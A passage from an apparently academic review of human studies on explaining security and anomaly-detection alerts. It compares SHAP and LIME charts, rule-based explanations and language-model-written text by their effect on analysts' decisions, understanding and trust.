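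Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that any of the three methods improved on the model's score alone. The analysts reviewed 500 transactions in each condition, but there were only three analysts, so the result may partly reflect their habits.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The study compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ mainly in what they substitute for an absent feature. Participants performed no better with any of the versions than without explanations, although they became more confident in their decisions. Versions that did well on standard automated measures, such as faithfulness, were not reliably clearer or more useful to people. A technically better attribution method therefore seems unlikely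 to produce the accuracy gain that Weerts and colleagues (2019) did not find.

### Choosing where to look first

Practitioners often describe a different benefit, which is knowing where to start. Eriksson and Grov (2022), in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one SOC. The interviewees compared two alerts about a port scan, in which an attacker probes a machine to learn which network services it offers. One alert came from a hand-written detection rule. The other came from a neural network and was shown with the three highest-scoring features from SHAP and from LIME.

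One interviewee said the methods showed "values (features) I never would have thought of checking" and would speed up the work. The top feature in the SHAP table was an unusual protocol value that never occurred in the legitimate traffic used for comparison. Without the table, an analyst might have checked it late or not at all.

*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (Antwarg, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports something similar from experts who check warranty claims for a large car manufacturer. These experts look for fraud and human error, not for faults in a running system. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and then tries to rebuild it. It learns to rebuild normal records well, so a large error suggests that a record is unusual. The researchers used SHAP to explain the values that the network rebuilt worst. Their display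 used red for features that contributed to the anomaly and blue for features that counted against it, with darker colours for higher scores.

The experts received the 114 most anomalous of 15,000 claims and decided which to investigate further. In interviews, four of the experts said they started with the darkest contributing features. They found the display more helpful for complicated claims than for common, easy ones, and needed about a day to get used to it. Antwarg and colleagues report that in more than 85% of the claims, the first one to three features explained the anomaly. Each claim had 1,000 features, so a good starting point could save a lot of searching. But the study had no comparison group working without the display, and the evidence about where the experts looked is self-reported.

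The second student experiment provides more direct evidence of a change in attention. Participants typed their reasons after each alert, and the researchers looked for terms that were much more common, or much less common, with SHAP than without it. In five of 14 alerts, SHAP seemed to have affected the reasoning:

| Fact about the pupil | SHAP value | Mentioned without SHAP | Mentioned with SHAP |
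|---|---|---|---|
| Absences (first alert) | 0.08 | 2 of 20 | 11 of 29 |
| Previous failure | 0.05 | 5 of 20 | 11 of 25 |
| Higher education | −0.08 | 1 of 17 | 8 of 27 |
| Absences (second alert) | 0.04 | 3 of 30 | 8 of 22 |
| Paid mathematics classes | −0.01 | 1 of 28 | 4 of 16 |

The largest values in this dataset were usually between 0.07 and 0.11, so a score of −0.01 should hardly have drawn attention to paid classes. Since the researchers searched many terms for large differences, some of these shifts may be due to chance. They found no case in which SHAP led people to stop considering a fact. The chart seems to have given people more to think about rather than narrowed their search, but with 13 facts there was little to narrow. Weerts and colleagues had expected SHAP to save time and effort only when there were many features.

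*Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (2025) found that the features SOC analysts considered important closely matched those that attribution methods picked out. This match may reassure analysts, but it also means the attributions mostly point to features they already check. The comparison cannot show whether attributions improve decisions.

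### Explanations that analysts did not open

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States recorded what a team of 11 security analysts did with explanations during live work (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022, *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*). The analysts investigated suspicious files, such as PDFs. A classifier labelled each file malicious, benign or uncertain, and a new tool used SHAP to rank the features behind the label. To avoid interrupting the analysts, the researchers added logging to the team's software that recorded who opened an explanation.

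Over 79 days, the classifier triggered 2,834 alerts, and analysts promoted 17 of them for deeper investigation. They opened the existing explanation in two of the nine cases promoted before the new tool arrived, and the new explanation in two of the eight promoted afterwards. They agreed with the classifier in 15 of the 16 cases where it gave a definite label, usually without opening an explanation.

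The tool's location probably explains some of this. Analysts saw the classifier's label in their main system, but had to open a menu in another program to see the explanation. Some said they didn't use the tool because they had missed the training session. These analysts seldom went out of their way to see an explanation, but they might have read one if it had been on the main screen. The published analysis covers only the 17 promoted cases, so it doesn't show whether explanations helped analysts dismiss any of the other 2,817 alerts.

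Nyre-Yu and colleagues concluded that analysts can often triage an alert more quickly by other means than by working out why one detector raised it. An analyst can examine the file itself and consult other tools, some of which may contradict the classifier. Rastogi and colleagues, who surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 analysts, also reported problems with generic explanations.

### What does a score of 0.18 mean?

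Analysts who do look at the scores may not know how to read them. In Eriksson's master's thesis, *A user centric approach to XAI in a SOC environment* (2022), which describes the SOC interviews in more detail, one interviewee said an analyst would have little idea whether a score of 0.18 was high or low. It looks tiny next to the sum of 8.2 in the table's heading, but substantial given that the network's output ran only from 0 to 1.

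Interviewees suggested replacing the numbers with colours or graphs, and some wanted to see every score instead of the top three. They objected to obscure abbreviations such as "swin", which stands for a window size in network traffic. They also wanted information from outside the model about which machines were inside the organisation, where the sensor was and what colleagues had concluded about earlier alerts of the same kind.

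Many also wanted to understand the model as a whole, which Eriksson and Grov had expected only data scientists to care about. The interviews didn't test comprehension, so it's unknown how many people misread the scores while believing they understood them.

The Sandia team heard similar complaints when it interviewed three people who maintained the classifier. The chart showed ten features out of hundreds, some with names such as "pdf text keyword view" that analysts would struggle to interpret. It also didn't show what in the file had triggered a feature, so an analyst had to open another program to find the evidence.

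All three maintainers wanted a confidence score and said the classifier's output would be hard to judge without one. SOC interviewees also asked for a score, and one imagined an analyst who had time only for alerts with confidence above 60%. An attribution can't replace the score because it shows which features pushed the model towards its answer, but not how often such answers are right.

### Doubting the model or defending a decision

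Attributions might also help people notice when a model relies on a spurious signal. Some students in the first experiment tried to use SHAP this way. When a chart looked counter-intuitive, they typically adjusted the model's confidence mentally. One group noticed that a capital gain had lowered the model's estimate of how likely a person was to have a high income, thought this made little sense, and gave the low estimate less weight. This evidence comes from reports written afterwards, and the students may have remembered their reasoning as tidier than it was.

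The second experiment tested whether this kind of check improves decisions. Another 20 students first rated how each fact about a pupil should affect the prediction, and the researchers measured how well SHAP matched those ratings. If people benefit from spotting unreasonable explanations, SHAP's effect on accuracy should depend on how well it matches their ratings. The researchers found no significant evidence that it did, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule it out.

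Model maintainers have a more obvious use for such checks. The Sandia maintainers regularly looked for wrong predictions and unusual cases, decided what the right answer was, and added useful examples to the training data. In interviews, they said an explanation tool could help them find similar cases and think of new features, but the researchers did not observe them using the tool to fix a defect.

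People can also use an attribution to justify a decision they have already made. Sandia's analysts had to identify malicious files and explain why they were malicious, and the researchers hoped the tool would help with both. The logs don't show whether anyone used it to write a justification. In the student experiments, participants treated an intuitive chart as evidence that the model was right, and SHAP changed some of the reasons they typed without measurably improving their accuracy. They may have borrowed reasons from the chart to support a choice they would have made anyway, but their answers can't show whether the reason or the decision came first.

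### When the highest score marks a symptom

A technician who starts with the highest score can end up checking the wrong part, as with the ventilation unit whose temperature sensor failed. Sipple and Youssef describe another example, a unit that warms incoming air with hot water. A valve controls the water, and a damper controls the air flow. At 11:40 one morning the supply water became cooler, and the anomaly score began to rise.

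| Time | Reading (normal value) | Share of the blame |
|---|---|---|
| 11:54 | Valve 100% open (50%) | Valve about 74% |
| 12:24 | Air flow 1.2 cubic feet per minute (0.5) | Valve and air flow 43% and 41% |

The valve had opened further to compensate for the cooler water, and the air flow had increased as the room cooled. The attribution gave these two readings nearly equal blame. Both were abnormal, so it described the symptoms correctly, but a technician who replaced the valve would have removed a working part and left the water too cool.

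Sipple and Youssef draw two lessons from this. The attribution can't distinguish between possible causes if the detector has too few independent measurements. The first abnormal readings may also be more informative about the cause than later ones, because a system reacts to its own faults. A technician who sees only the 12:24 chart misses the evidence that the trouble started on the hot-water side.

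Some detectors have a further problem. They predict what a reading should be and raise an alert if the actual reading is too different. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023) argues that Shapley values, LIME and another common method called integrated gradients don't explain that difference. Suppose a model predicts a room temperature *f*(*x*) from inputs *x*, such as the valve position, while the thermometer reads *y*. The anomaly is the gap *f*(*x*) − *y*. A method that compares the inputs with baseline values *x*₀ has to divide up this change:

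[*f*(*x*) − *y*] − [*f*(*x*₀) − *y*] = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀)

The attributions explain why the model expected 21 degrees, but the technician needs to know why the room is cold. If the model predicts 21 degrees, and 18 for the baseline, the attributions add up to 3 whether the room is at a normal 21 degrees or an alarming 12, because the thermometer reading cancels out of the calculation.

Attributions can still help identify the affected part of a machine. Sipple and Youssef compared them with records of 53 repairs to ventilation units, and in 51 cases the attributions included at least one measurement related to the fault. In the other two, technicians had repaired the unit long after it first failed. The criterion for a match was loose, since an air-flow reading counted as a match for a broken damper, and the comparison doesn't show whether attributions would have helped technicians find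 the fault faster.

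## Are plain-language explanations better than feature attributions?

Most people prefer a sentence to a chart of feature attributions, and they say they understand the sentence better. When researchers test people's understanding, the advantage of text shrinks or disappears. There seems to be no experiment in which working operators judged some alerts with a SHAP chart and others with the same attributions in words, so it is unknown which format leads to better decisions.

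The plain-language explanations here describe the decision of a separate model, such as the detector that scored the payroll clerk's login, not a language model's own diagnosis.

### Text written with and without the attributions

For that login, the detector's attributions were +0.45 for the failed passwords and +0.25 for the new country. A template or a language model can express this as a sentence: "The detector rated this login suspicious mainly because of the failed passwords, and partly because the country was new." The sentence keeps the ranking of the two features but omits the amounts, which SOC interviewees had found hard to interpret.

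A language model can also write such a sentence without seeing any attributions. It receives the login details and the detector's verdict, and infers which details probably mattered. The sentence may read just as well, but it is a guess about how the detector reached its verdict.

In *Can LLMs Explain AI?*, Freitas, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) measured how good such guesses are. They trained classifiers on three intrusion-detection datasets and asked two language models which features had influenced the classifiers most. The models were GPT-5, a large commercial model, and GPT-OSS-20B, which is small enough for an organisation to run on its own machines. Each received a description of the classifier, the meaning of every feature, 50 rows of data, and 50 of the classifier's predictions next to the right answers. The researchers counted how many of the language model's top three features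 were also among SHAP's or LIME's top three.

| Dataset | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-20B | Three random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (6 features) | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| Second (9 features) | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| Third (41 features) | 33% | 0% | 10% |
| Average over all seven traffic classes | 67% | 33% | 34% |

The last column is a calculation added for comparison. In the first dataset, three of the six features counted as right, so random picks would score 50% on average. In the third, SHAP and LIME disagreed about one feature, so four of the 41 features counted as right.

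On average, GPT-OSS-20B did no better than random picks. GPT-5 did much better, but its perfect score came on the dataset where the leading features were failed logins, login attempts and IP address reputation. Most people in security would have suspected those three without knowing anything about the classifier.

In the first dataset, both language models overrated the user agent, the label a browser or other program uses to identify itself. SHAP gave it almost no importance. An odd user agent is a familiar sign of an automated attack, so an explanation that cited it would probably have convinced many analysts despite being unfaithful.

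SHAP and LIME only approximate what a classifier does, but they probe it by changing its inputs, whereas the language models were given just 50 of its outputs. Freitas and colleagues report that the models' text followed the classifier much more closely once they added SHAP values and LIME rules to the prompt, although they give no score for this. An operator can't tell from the wording of an explanation whether the language model was given the attributions, so the developer has to make sure that it was.

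### Which format people prefer

Because of these errors, the team used only text written from the attributions when it asked people for their opinions. The 38 participants were security professionals, researchers, enthusiasts and some people without a technical background. They rated SHAP and LIME charts for the six-feature classifier and a text from each language model, then chose the most useful of the three.

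| Number of participants (of 38) | Charts | GPT-5 text | GPT-OSS-20B text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose it as most useful | 3 | 22 | 13 |
| Found it easy to understand | 14 | 25 | 20 |
| Found its information highly relevant | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Rated it adequate for non-technical use | 8 | 15 | 16 |
| Rated it adequate for technical use | 21 | 19 | 23 |

Of the 38 people, 35 chose one of the two text options and three chose the charts. If everyone had picked at random, only about 25 would have chosen text.

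The margin is much smaller in the ratings, and the charts did slightly better than GPT-5's text for technical use. That rating may matter more to operators than the overall vote, because only six of the participants had advanced knowledge of cybersecurity, and Freitas and colleagues do not report how those six voted. Fifteen had only basic knowledge, and 12 knew nothing about explainable AI, so it isn't surprising that the group found a SHAP chart difficult. Nobody had to judge an alert, so the study doesn't show whether the preferred text would have led to better triage.

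Developers can use both formats together. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts from five explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, with and without text that a language model had written about the chart. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust in the AI by 0.26. Both ratings rose in all seven scenarios, and participants who had seen the fewest such charts gained the most. An analyst who reads SHAP charts every day would therefore probably gain less than the average participant.

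These ratings measure how well people felt they understood. Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants could correctly say what a chart showed or whether the extra trust was deserved.

A smaller study, *AnomalyExplainerBot* (Balasubramanian, Kankanamge and colleagues, 2025), used a chatbot closer to an operator's own tools. Users upload a system's log files, a classifier flags abnormal entries, and a language model describes each one, with possible causes and recommended actions. A separate tab shows attribution charts and diagrams of the classifier's attention (how strongly it connected the words in an entry with one another).

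Thirteen people tried the system. Four of them could be considered operators: two system administrators, a security analyst and a site reliability engineer. Most of the 13 found the chatbot's explanations helpful. Seven did not use the charts or did not find them useful, while four found them very useful.

Display problems weaken what looks like more evidence for text. The charts often failed to load or appeared as raw web-page code, and one participant complained of this and of not understanding the charts in the same comment. Users also most valued the chatbot's recommended actions and likely causes, which are not part of a feature attribution, so some of their preference for text may be a preference for advice.

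Text explanations can also be hard to read. Balasubramanian and colleagues applied standard readability formulas to the chatbot's reports on the classifier's attention, and the results ranged from late high school to early college level. The reports were written in full sentences, but they described the inside of a neural network, such as the model's "most focused heads." Many users without a background in machine learning found them too technical or too poorly explained.

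### A preference for rules

If people like text partly for what it contains, a fair comparison should separate the wording from the content. Feng (2023), in *PARs*, partly does this, though that was not the study's purpose. Feng asked 30 people who regularly use anomaly detection at work to rank several forms of explanation by usefulness. They used anomaly detection to predict equipment failures, monitor industrial processes and detect network intrusions, so they were much more like operators than most participants in this area of research.

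All participants saw explanations of the same anomaly in a water tank. The water level was 11.1, the pump was on, the outlet valve was closed and the temperature was 25.

| Form | Explanation, slightly simplified | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| PAR, Feng's own method | If the level is above 10 and the pump is on, the valve should be open. It is closed. | 1.4 |
| Anchor, another rule method | If the level is above 10, the pump is on and the valve is closed, the case is an anomaly. | 2.3 |
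| LIME | Level above 10: +0.3; pump on: +0.2; valve closed: +0.4; temperature below 30: −0.1 | 3.8 |
| SHAP | Level: +0.3; pump: +0.2; valve: +0.4; temperature: −0.1 | 4.1 |

Of the 30 participants, 24 ranked Feng's rule first. They said it was easier to understand and gave concrete information about the suspect feature.

Feng put a sentence under every explanation, so participants were not simply choosing words over numbers. For SHAP, they read that level, pump and valve pushed the probability of an anomaly up and temperature pushed it down, but they still ranked SHAP far below the rules. The most popular rule included the fact that the valve should have been open, which is missing from an attribution such as "valve +0.4" even when it is written as a sentence.

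A rule of this kind also describes how the tank normally behaves, whereas an attribution describes the detector. Feng's method searches normal data for regularities that hold at least 90% of the time. When a detector reports an anomaly, the method looks for regularities that the case violates. The detector may have reacted to something else, so the rule can be true of the tank without explaining why the detector raised the alarm. Somebody who has to stop the tank from overflowing may not mind, because the broken regularity is itself evidence of a problem. But a maintainer trying to find out why the detector keeps raising false alarms would need an explanation of the detector.

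The study is limited because participants ranked the forms on a single example, and Feng, who invented the winning form, asked them to assume that every explanation was accurate. In practice, every method is sometimes wrong, and a clear rule doesn't help an operator if it points to the wrong valve. In a separate test, Feng altered one to three features of normal records. Feng's rules identified 66% of the altered features, compared with 59% for SHAP and 39% for LIME.

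### Testing what people understood

One online experiment varied the type and format of explanations independently. Its 280 participants, recruited from the general public, guessed either a person's weight category or a defendant's risk of reoffending, then saw an AI's prediction. For each task, six groups of 20 people also saw an explanation, with one group for each combination of type (feature attribution, rule or counterfactual) and format (chart or text). A control group of 20 saw only the prediction.

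To test understanding, the researchers asked participants which features the AI had relied on, and compared the answers with the explanation:

- precision = chosen features that appear in the explanation ÷ all chosen features
- recall = chosen features that appear in the explanation ÷ all features in the explanation

Suppose an explanation of the clerk's alert mentions failed logins and the new country. An analyst who names those two and the time of day has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 2/2.

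The type of explanation clearly affected precision. In the weight task, median precision was 0.9 with rules, above 0.5 with attributions, and about 0.3 with counterfactuals, which was no better than in the control group. Presenting explanations as charts or text made no measurable difference to precision in either task.

Format affected recall only in the weight task. People who saw attributions or rules picked out more of the important features when the explanations were written as text, while people who saw counterfactuals did better with charts. This is some of the most direct evidence that putting an attribution into words helps people take it in, but it comes from groups of 20.

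The low precision for counterfactuals is partly due to how the researchers measured it. A counterfactual mentions only the features that would have to change, so a participant who correctly suspects that the AI also used other features loses points for naming them. The test therefore measures whether people can repeat what an explanation contains, and only indirectly whether they understand the AI.

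People's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their precision or recall. This considerably weakens the case for text, because most of the evidence for it consists of such ratings. The 0.35-point gain that Truss and colleagues found may reflect better understanding or just the comfort of reading familiar words.

In the weight task, charts raised people's confidence in their final answers more than text did, at least when the AI had disagreed with their first guess. The researchers suspected that a complicated-looking chart makes people think more work went into the prediction.

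### The same advice as a chart, rules or sentences

*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle et al., 2025) measured performance as well as understanding. Its 213 online participants had to soft-boil eggs with a simulated machine called Eggsbert. The machine had six settings, including the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. A real cook can't adjust the altitude, but the researchers wanted a familiar version of an engineer's task, tuning a machine whose settings interact.

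An optimisation program recommended settings that were slightly wrong, and participants had five tries to correct them. The explanation showed them which settings to leave alone and which to change, with a range for each. Three groups of 71 people received this information as a bar chart, as a list of rules or as sentences. GPT-4 wrote the sentences from the program's output, and the researchers checked them for errors.

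| | Bar chart | Rules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of tries, counted from 0 | 1.56 | 1.47 | 1.72 |
| "I was able to understand the AI recommendations" (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| "I was able to understand how the egg cooking machine works" (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, nor were the differences in success rate, trust or workload. On average, the group given sentences needed slightly more tries than the others.

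With 71 people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.47 standard deviations between two formats. That is about 15 percentage points, because individual success rates had a standard deviation of 32 points. The experiment could easily have missed an improvement of ten perfect eggs per hundred. The title's claim that format does not matter is therefore too strong, although the results make a very large advantage for any format unlikely.

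The other half of the title also needs qualification. Participants cooked 54% of their eggs perfectly with an explanation and 29% without one. But everyone cooked the three eggs without an explanation first, after a practice egg, so they had more experience by the time they saw the explanations. The explanations also narrowed the range for each setting, which the program's recommendation did not, so they were closer to extra advice than to reasons for advice already given. The gain therefore doesn't contradict the tiny average benefit in Haag's meta-analysis.

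Chakraborty and colleagues note that their explanations were accurate and that participants probably had no strong opinions about which settings should matter. SOC analysts often do. A chart that contradicts an analyst's opinion might have a different effect from a sentence that does, and the egg experiment couldn't show this.

### Plain language in simulated triage

The only experiment here that measured the accuracy of security decisions with plain-language explanations is by Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security sorted simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives. An AI made a recommendation for each alert. Every participant judged 16 alerts, four with each of the following:

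- a display of the AI's confidence, using bars and colours
- two or three sentences of plain language, giving an observation, the reasoning and a conclusion
- a counterfactual, with sliders for trying out other changes
- a hybrid, which showed a confidence bar and let the participant open a written explanation

| | Confidence | Plain language | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
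| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust (0 to 100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first answer | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Plain language was the fastest format. At these speeds, an analyst with sixty alerts would need about 17 minutes with plain language and 21 with counterfactuals. Plain language was also six percentage points more accurate than the confidence display, but Rajhans does not list this difference among the statistically significant ones. With 24 people judging four alerts each, it amounts to about six more correct answers out of 96.

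The more accurate formats, the counterfactuals and the hybrid, also used written language. For example, participants given counterfactuals read that an alert would have lower priority if the source address were not on a list of known threats. The hybrid included a written explanation like the one in the plain-language condition, but accuracy was 11 points higher with the hybrid. The confidence bar may have helped participants decide when to read closely.

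Counterfactuals gave participants something to test against their own knowledge, but took more time and effort. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) found a similar trade-off in *From Facts to Foils*, in which 17 people evaluated explanations for smart environments, such as rooms with automated lights and heating. They preferred a simple statement of the cause when time was short, and a counterfactual when they wanted to fix a problem. If the same holds for operators, a sentence giving the cause might suit triage, while a counterfactual might suit diagnosis or repair, even though it takes longer.

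Rajhans's experiment can't show whether plain-language explanations are better than feature attributions, because no participant saw feature attributions. It also had no condition that showed the AI's answer alone, since even the confidence display added the AI's confidence.

Another weakness is that each format was shown with only four alerts. Rajhans varied the order of the formats between participants but does not report whether the alerts paired with each format also varied. If each format always appeared with the same four, one easy alert could change the ranking. Replacing an alert that half the participants get right with one that everybody gets right would raise a format's accuracy by 12.5 points, twice the gap between plain language and the confidence display.

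The published statistics make this possibility harder to dismiss. The test of whether accuracy differed between formats is an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between formats with the remaining variation in individual scores. The average accuracy was 74%, so the variation between formats is

24 × (0.09² + 0.03² + 0.04² + 0.08²) / 3 = 0.136

Rajhans reports a ratio of 18.42, which implies a remaining variance of 0.136 / 18.42 = 0.0074, or a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. That is small, given that a single alert was worth 25 points to a participant's score. Scores could vary this little if nearly everyone got the same alerts right and the same alerts wrong, in which case the choice of alerts for each format would matter a great deal.

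Rajhans presents the trust scores as a measure of calibration, meaning how well people's trust matches the AI's reliability. The scores come from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so a higher score means only that people trusted the AI more. Measuring calibration would require knowing when the AI was right, but the paper reports neither the AI's accuracy nor how often participants followed its mistakes. Rajhans also calls the changed answers under the hybrid (23%) "justified" reversals, but the paper's definition counts every change, including those from right to wrong.

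The missing over-reliance rate is especially important for plain-language explanations. People may have been faster with them because the sentences were easy to use, or because they accepted the sentences without checking. Rajhans saw signs of unchecked acceptance among novices.

Half of the participants were students, and the paper does not report the analysts' accuracy separately. Rajhans, who works for the security software vendor Palo Alto Networks, recommends treating the results as preliminary until larger studies in real SOCs confirm them.

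### The missing comparison with SHAP

Other related studies do not compare plain-language explanations with feature attributions directly. The experiments with fraud analysts did not include text explanations, and the ExTriage study always showed its counterfactual sentence with a SHAP chart. Haag's meta-analysis found that no explanation type was clearly better than the others, but it did not cover plain language separately.

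In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed six systems that turn SHAP values into prose and found that their developers had evaluated them only by the quality of the text, using readers' ratings, comprehension surveys and automatic grading.

TalkToModel, a system that answers questions about a model in conversation, is a partial exception. Truss and colleagues cite it as evidence that conversational explanations can improve performance on objective tasks. But its users could query the model and its data directly, so they had access to more information than a chart or fixed paragraph would contain.

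Lukassen and colleagues ran their own tests with two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human readers. In one task, the language models had to estimate how far off a forecast of a household's electricity use was, choosing among four ranges of error. They were right 41.7% of the time when they saw the data, the SHAP values and the forecasting model's general performance. When they also saw a well-written explanation of this information, they were right 39.2% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Written explanations did not improve accuracy in any of the four other tasks either.

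This is weak evidence about people. A language model can easily read a table of nine SHAP values, while a tired analyst may not, so an analyst has more to gain from a good paraphrase. But the result makes sense, because text that only restates the attributions adds no information and can help only by making them easier to find or understand. When the attributions are of little use for a decision, as in the experiments with students and fraud analysts, we shouldn't expect better wording to help much.

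Text can help a lot when it contains an argument that the reader can check. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports such a case, a 2026 experiment with questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. People who saw only an AI's answer were right 48.5% of the time, and people who also saw an explanation written by a language model were right 72.5% of the time. The AI alone scored 60%. Explanations written by experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%, so putting an explanation in words was not enough to produce the larger gain.

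The LSAT experiment had no group with feature attributions, and its participants were not operators. LSAT questions also suit text explanations better than security alerts do, because each question contains everything needed to answer it. A reader can therefore follow the explanation step by step and notice where it goes wrong. An analyst who reads a clear explanation of the clerk's login may still have to find out whether the clerk is on holiday.

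For an organisation that has to choose a format now, these results support putting a short sentence first, because people find it easier to read than a chart and no experiment has shown that it leads to worse decisions. The sentence should come from the detector's actual attributions and, where possible, include what normal behaviour would have looked like. Analysts should be able to open the chart in the same program.

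A direct test would give one group of operators only the AI's answer, a second group the answer with a SHAP chart, and a third the answer with the same attributions written as sentences. Each alert would have to appear equally often in all three conditions. If each operator saw only one condition, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between chart and text would take about 390 people per group. The study would need fewer people if every operator worked in all three conditions in a varied order, but probably still many more than the 12 analysts in Rajhans's experiment.

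## How technical should an explanation be, and for whom?

Security analysts say they want short explanations with the evidence and a next step during triage, and more technical explanations when they investigate or review an incident. Designers could reasonably start from these preferences, but no published experiment seems to have shown convincingly that operators make better decisions when the level of detail matches their role.

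An explanation's technicality is how much a reader needs to know about the model, statistics or the system's internals to follow it. This is separate from length. "Failed logins +0.45" is much more technical than a full page that teaches a new analyst how password guessing works.

### What analysts ask for

Rastogi and colleagues ran the largest study of this question. They surveyed 248 SOC professionals, then held 24 interviews of 30 to 70 minutes. Nine interviewees worked in Tier 1, eleven in Tier 2 and four in Tier 3, and all had one to seven years of experience. Some also judged sample explanations that a language model had written for realistic alerts, such as a phishing link.

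For triage, the interviewees wanted indicators of compromise (traces of an attack, such as a known malicious domain) and a clear next step. One said, "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations." They rarely mentioned using charts of feature scores or estimates of the model's uncertainty in real time. Several thought feature attributions would be useful later, for investigating an incident in depth or explaining a risk to someone else.

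Interviewees also wanted context. An analyst who sees that a model is 92% confident in a phishing alert may want to know which logs or past incidents support that figure. One interviewee complained that a popular detection tool lacked "the organizational perspective", meaning that it didn't account for which machines and people mattered most. Interviewees also wanted to see how alerts were related, because a phishing email and a later change in somebody's access rights may be part of the same attack.

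Much of this information has to come from other software. In the clerk example, the detector can't show that the account can approve salary payments, or that a colleague's account had a similar login an hour earlier. Analysts are therefore asking more for help with the incident than for an explanation of the model.

Adding context can introduce mistakes, as one of the paper's examples shows. Three log lines record a failed password for the user "admin", that user's switch to the root account, and an outbound connection. The sample narrative describes the first step as brute-force access, which normally means trying many passwords, but the log contains only one failed attempt. It also classifies the sequence as use of the Windows command shell, although the commands come from a Unix-type system. A Tier 1 analyst who read only the narrative would probably not notice either problem.

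The interviews are good evidence of what analysts think they need, but weaker evidence of what they would use, since people at Sandia rarely opened explanations during live work. Rastogi and colleagues recruited partly by asking participants to pass on the invitation, which can over-represent well-connected people. They also don't report how many survey respondents preferred each format, so the findings above rest mainly on the 24 interviews.

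The kind of detail people wanted depended on their experience. Several interviewees with at least three years in a SOC had little use for step-by-step repair instructions or basic descriptions of an attack, but thought newcomers would benefit from them. Novices may therefore need more explanation of the attack and less of the model than veterans do. A single setting from "simple" to "detailed" can't meet both needs.

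### A curve linking detail to trust

Rastogi and colleagues summarise their findings as a curve in which trust is low when an alert comes without a reason, rises with a moderate amount of explanation, and falls again when there is too much. They propose that the best level of explanation differs for each type of analyst. The idea is plausible, but the published data do not show trust falling with too much explanation.

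To build the curve, the researchers divided the interviews into short statements, used their own judgment to code each one for the level of detail it concerned and the trust it expressed, and averaged the trust scores at each level. For example, an analyst said, "I'd trust the system if it summarizes the threat quickly." The researchers coded this as high trust at moderate detail and low trust at extreme detail, although the quote includes nothing about extreme detail.

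The paper prints 20 of the coded statements, from ten analysts, with trust scored out of 10. The averages below are calculated from those statements.

| Level of detail | Statements | Range of trust scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 4 to 5 | 4.75 |
| Medium | 10 | 6 to 7 | 6.5 |
| High | 6 | 8 to 9 | 8.3 |

Trust rises with the level of detail throughout the published data. Each of the ten analysts contributed two statements about different levels of detail, and in every pair the more detailed level has the higher score. Rastogi and colleagues draw a curve in which trust eventually falls, but they label the falling part "Overload zone?", with a question mark. They left out some data for lack of space, so the fall may appear in the unpublished statements.

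Every low-detail statement also scores below every medium-detail one, and every medium-detail statement scores below every high-detail one. This is suspicious because real opinions would normally overlap. The researchers may have let an analyst's enthusiasm influence how they coded the level of detail. For instance, they coded one statement praising a list of immediate actions as high detail and another praising the same kind of list as medium.

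The printed statements also don't identify the analysts' tiers, so they can't show that the best level of technical detail differs between Tier 1 and Tier 3. The team used reflexive thematic analysis, which relies on researchers' interpretation and doesn't require two people to code the same statement the same way. This method is suited to discovering that analysts complain about overload, but not to measuring the point at which overload begins.

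Even an accurate curve of analysts' trust in explanations would not show which explanations improve their decisions. One interviewee reasoned that extra information that was 60% accurate would still save time about 60% of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience when to rely on it. The interviewee overlooked the harm it could do the other 40% of the time. Analysts also may not learn from those mistakes, because one who closes a real intrusion as harmless may never find out.

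### CORTEX, a design that adapts to the analyst

CORTEX, a proposed system based on the curve, chooses how much to show according to the analyst's tier, the severity of the alert and the stage of the work. One component keeps a profile of each analyst and controls access. Another gathers past incidents and outside intelligence about attackers. A third writes the explanation in layers, and a fourth records which layers people open so the system can adjust what it shows by default.

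Rastogi and colleagues illustrate the layers with a phishing email sent to a finance department:

| View | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | A threat score of 91 out of 100, the sender's known malicious domain, and an instruction to isolate the device |
| Tier 2 | When the email arrived, when somebody opened it and when its hidden program ran; the device's owner, who leads the finance team; similarities to earlier phishing |
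| Tier 3 | Feature attributions, the type of model and its training data, and codes from a public catalogue of attack techniques |

The division follows what the interviewees said they wanted, but it gives the least evidence to the person who has to act first. The Tier 1 analyst is told to isolate a device, but only the next view shows that it belongs to the head of the finance team. That fact takes a few words and could change the decision. A short explanation should leave out what the reader doesn't need for the next decision, and whether a fact is technical is only a rough guide to whether the reader needs it.

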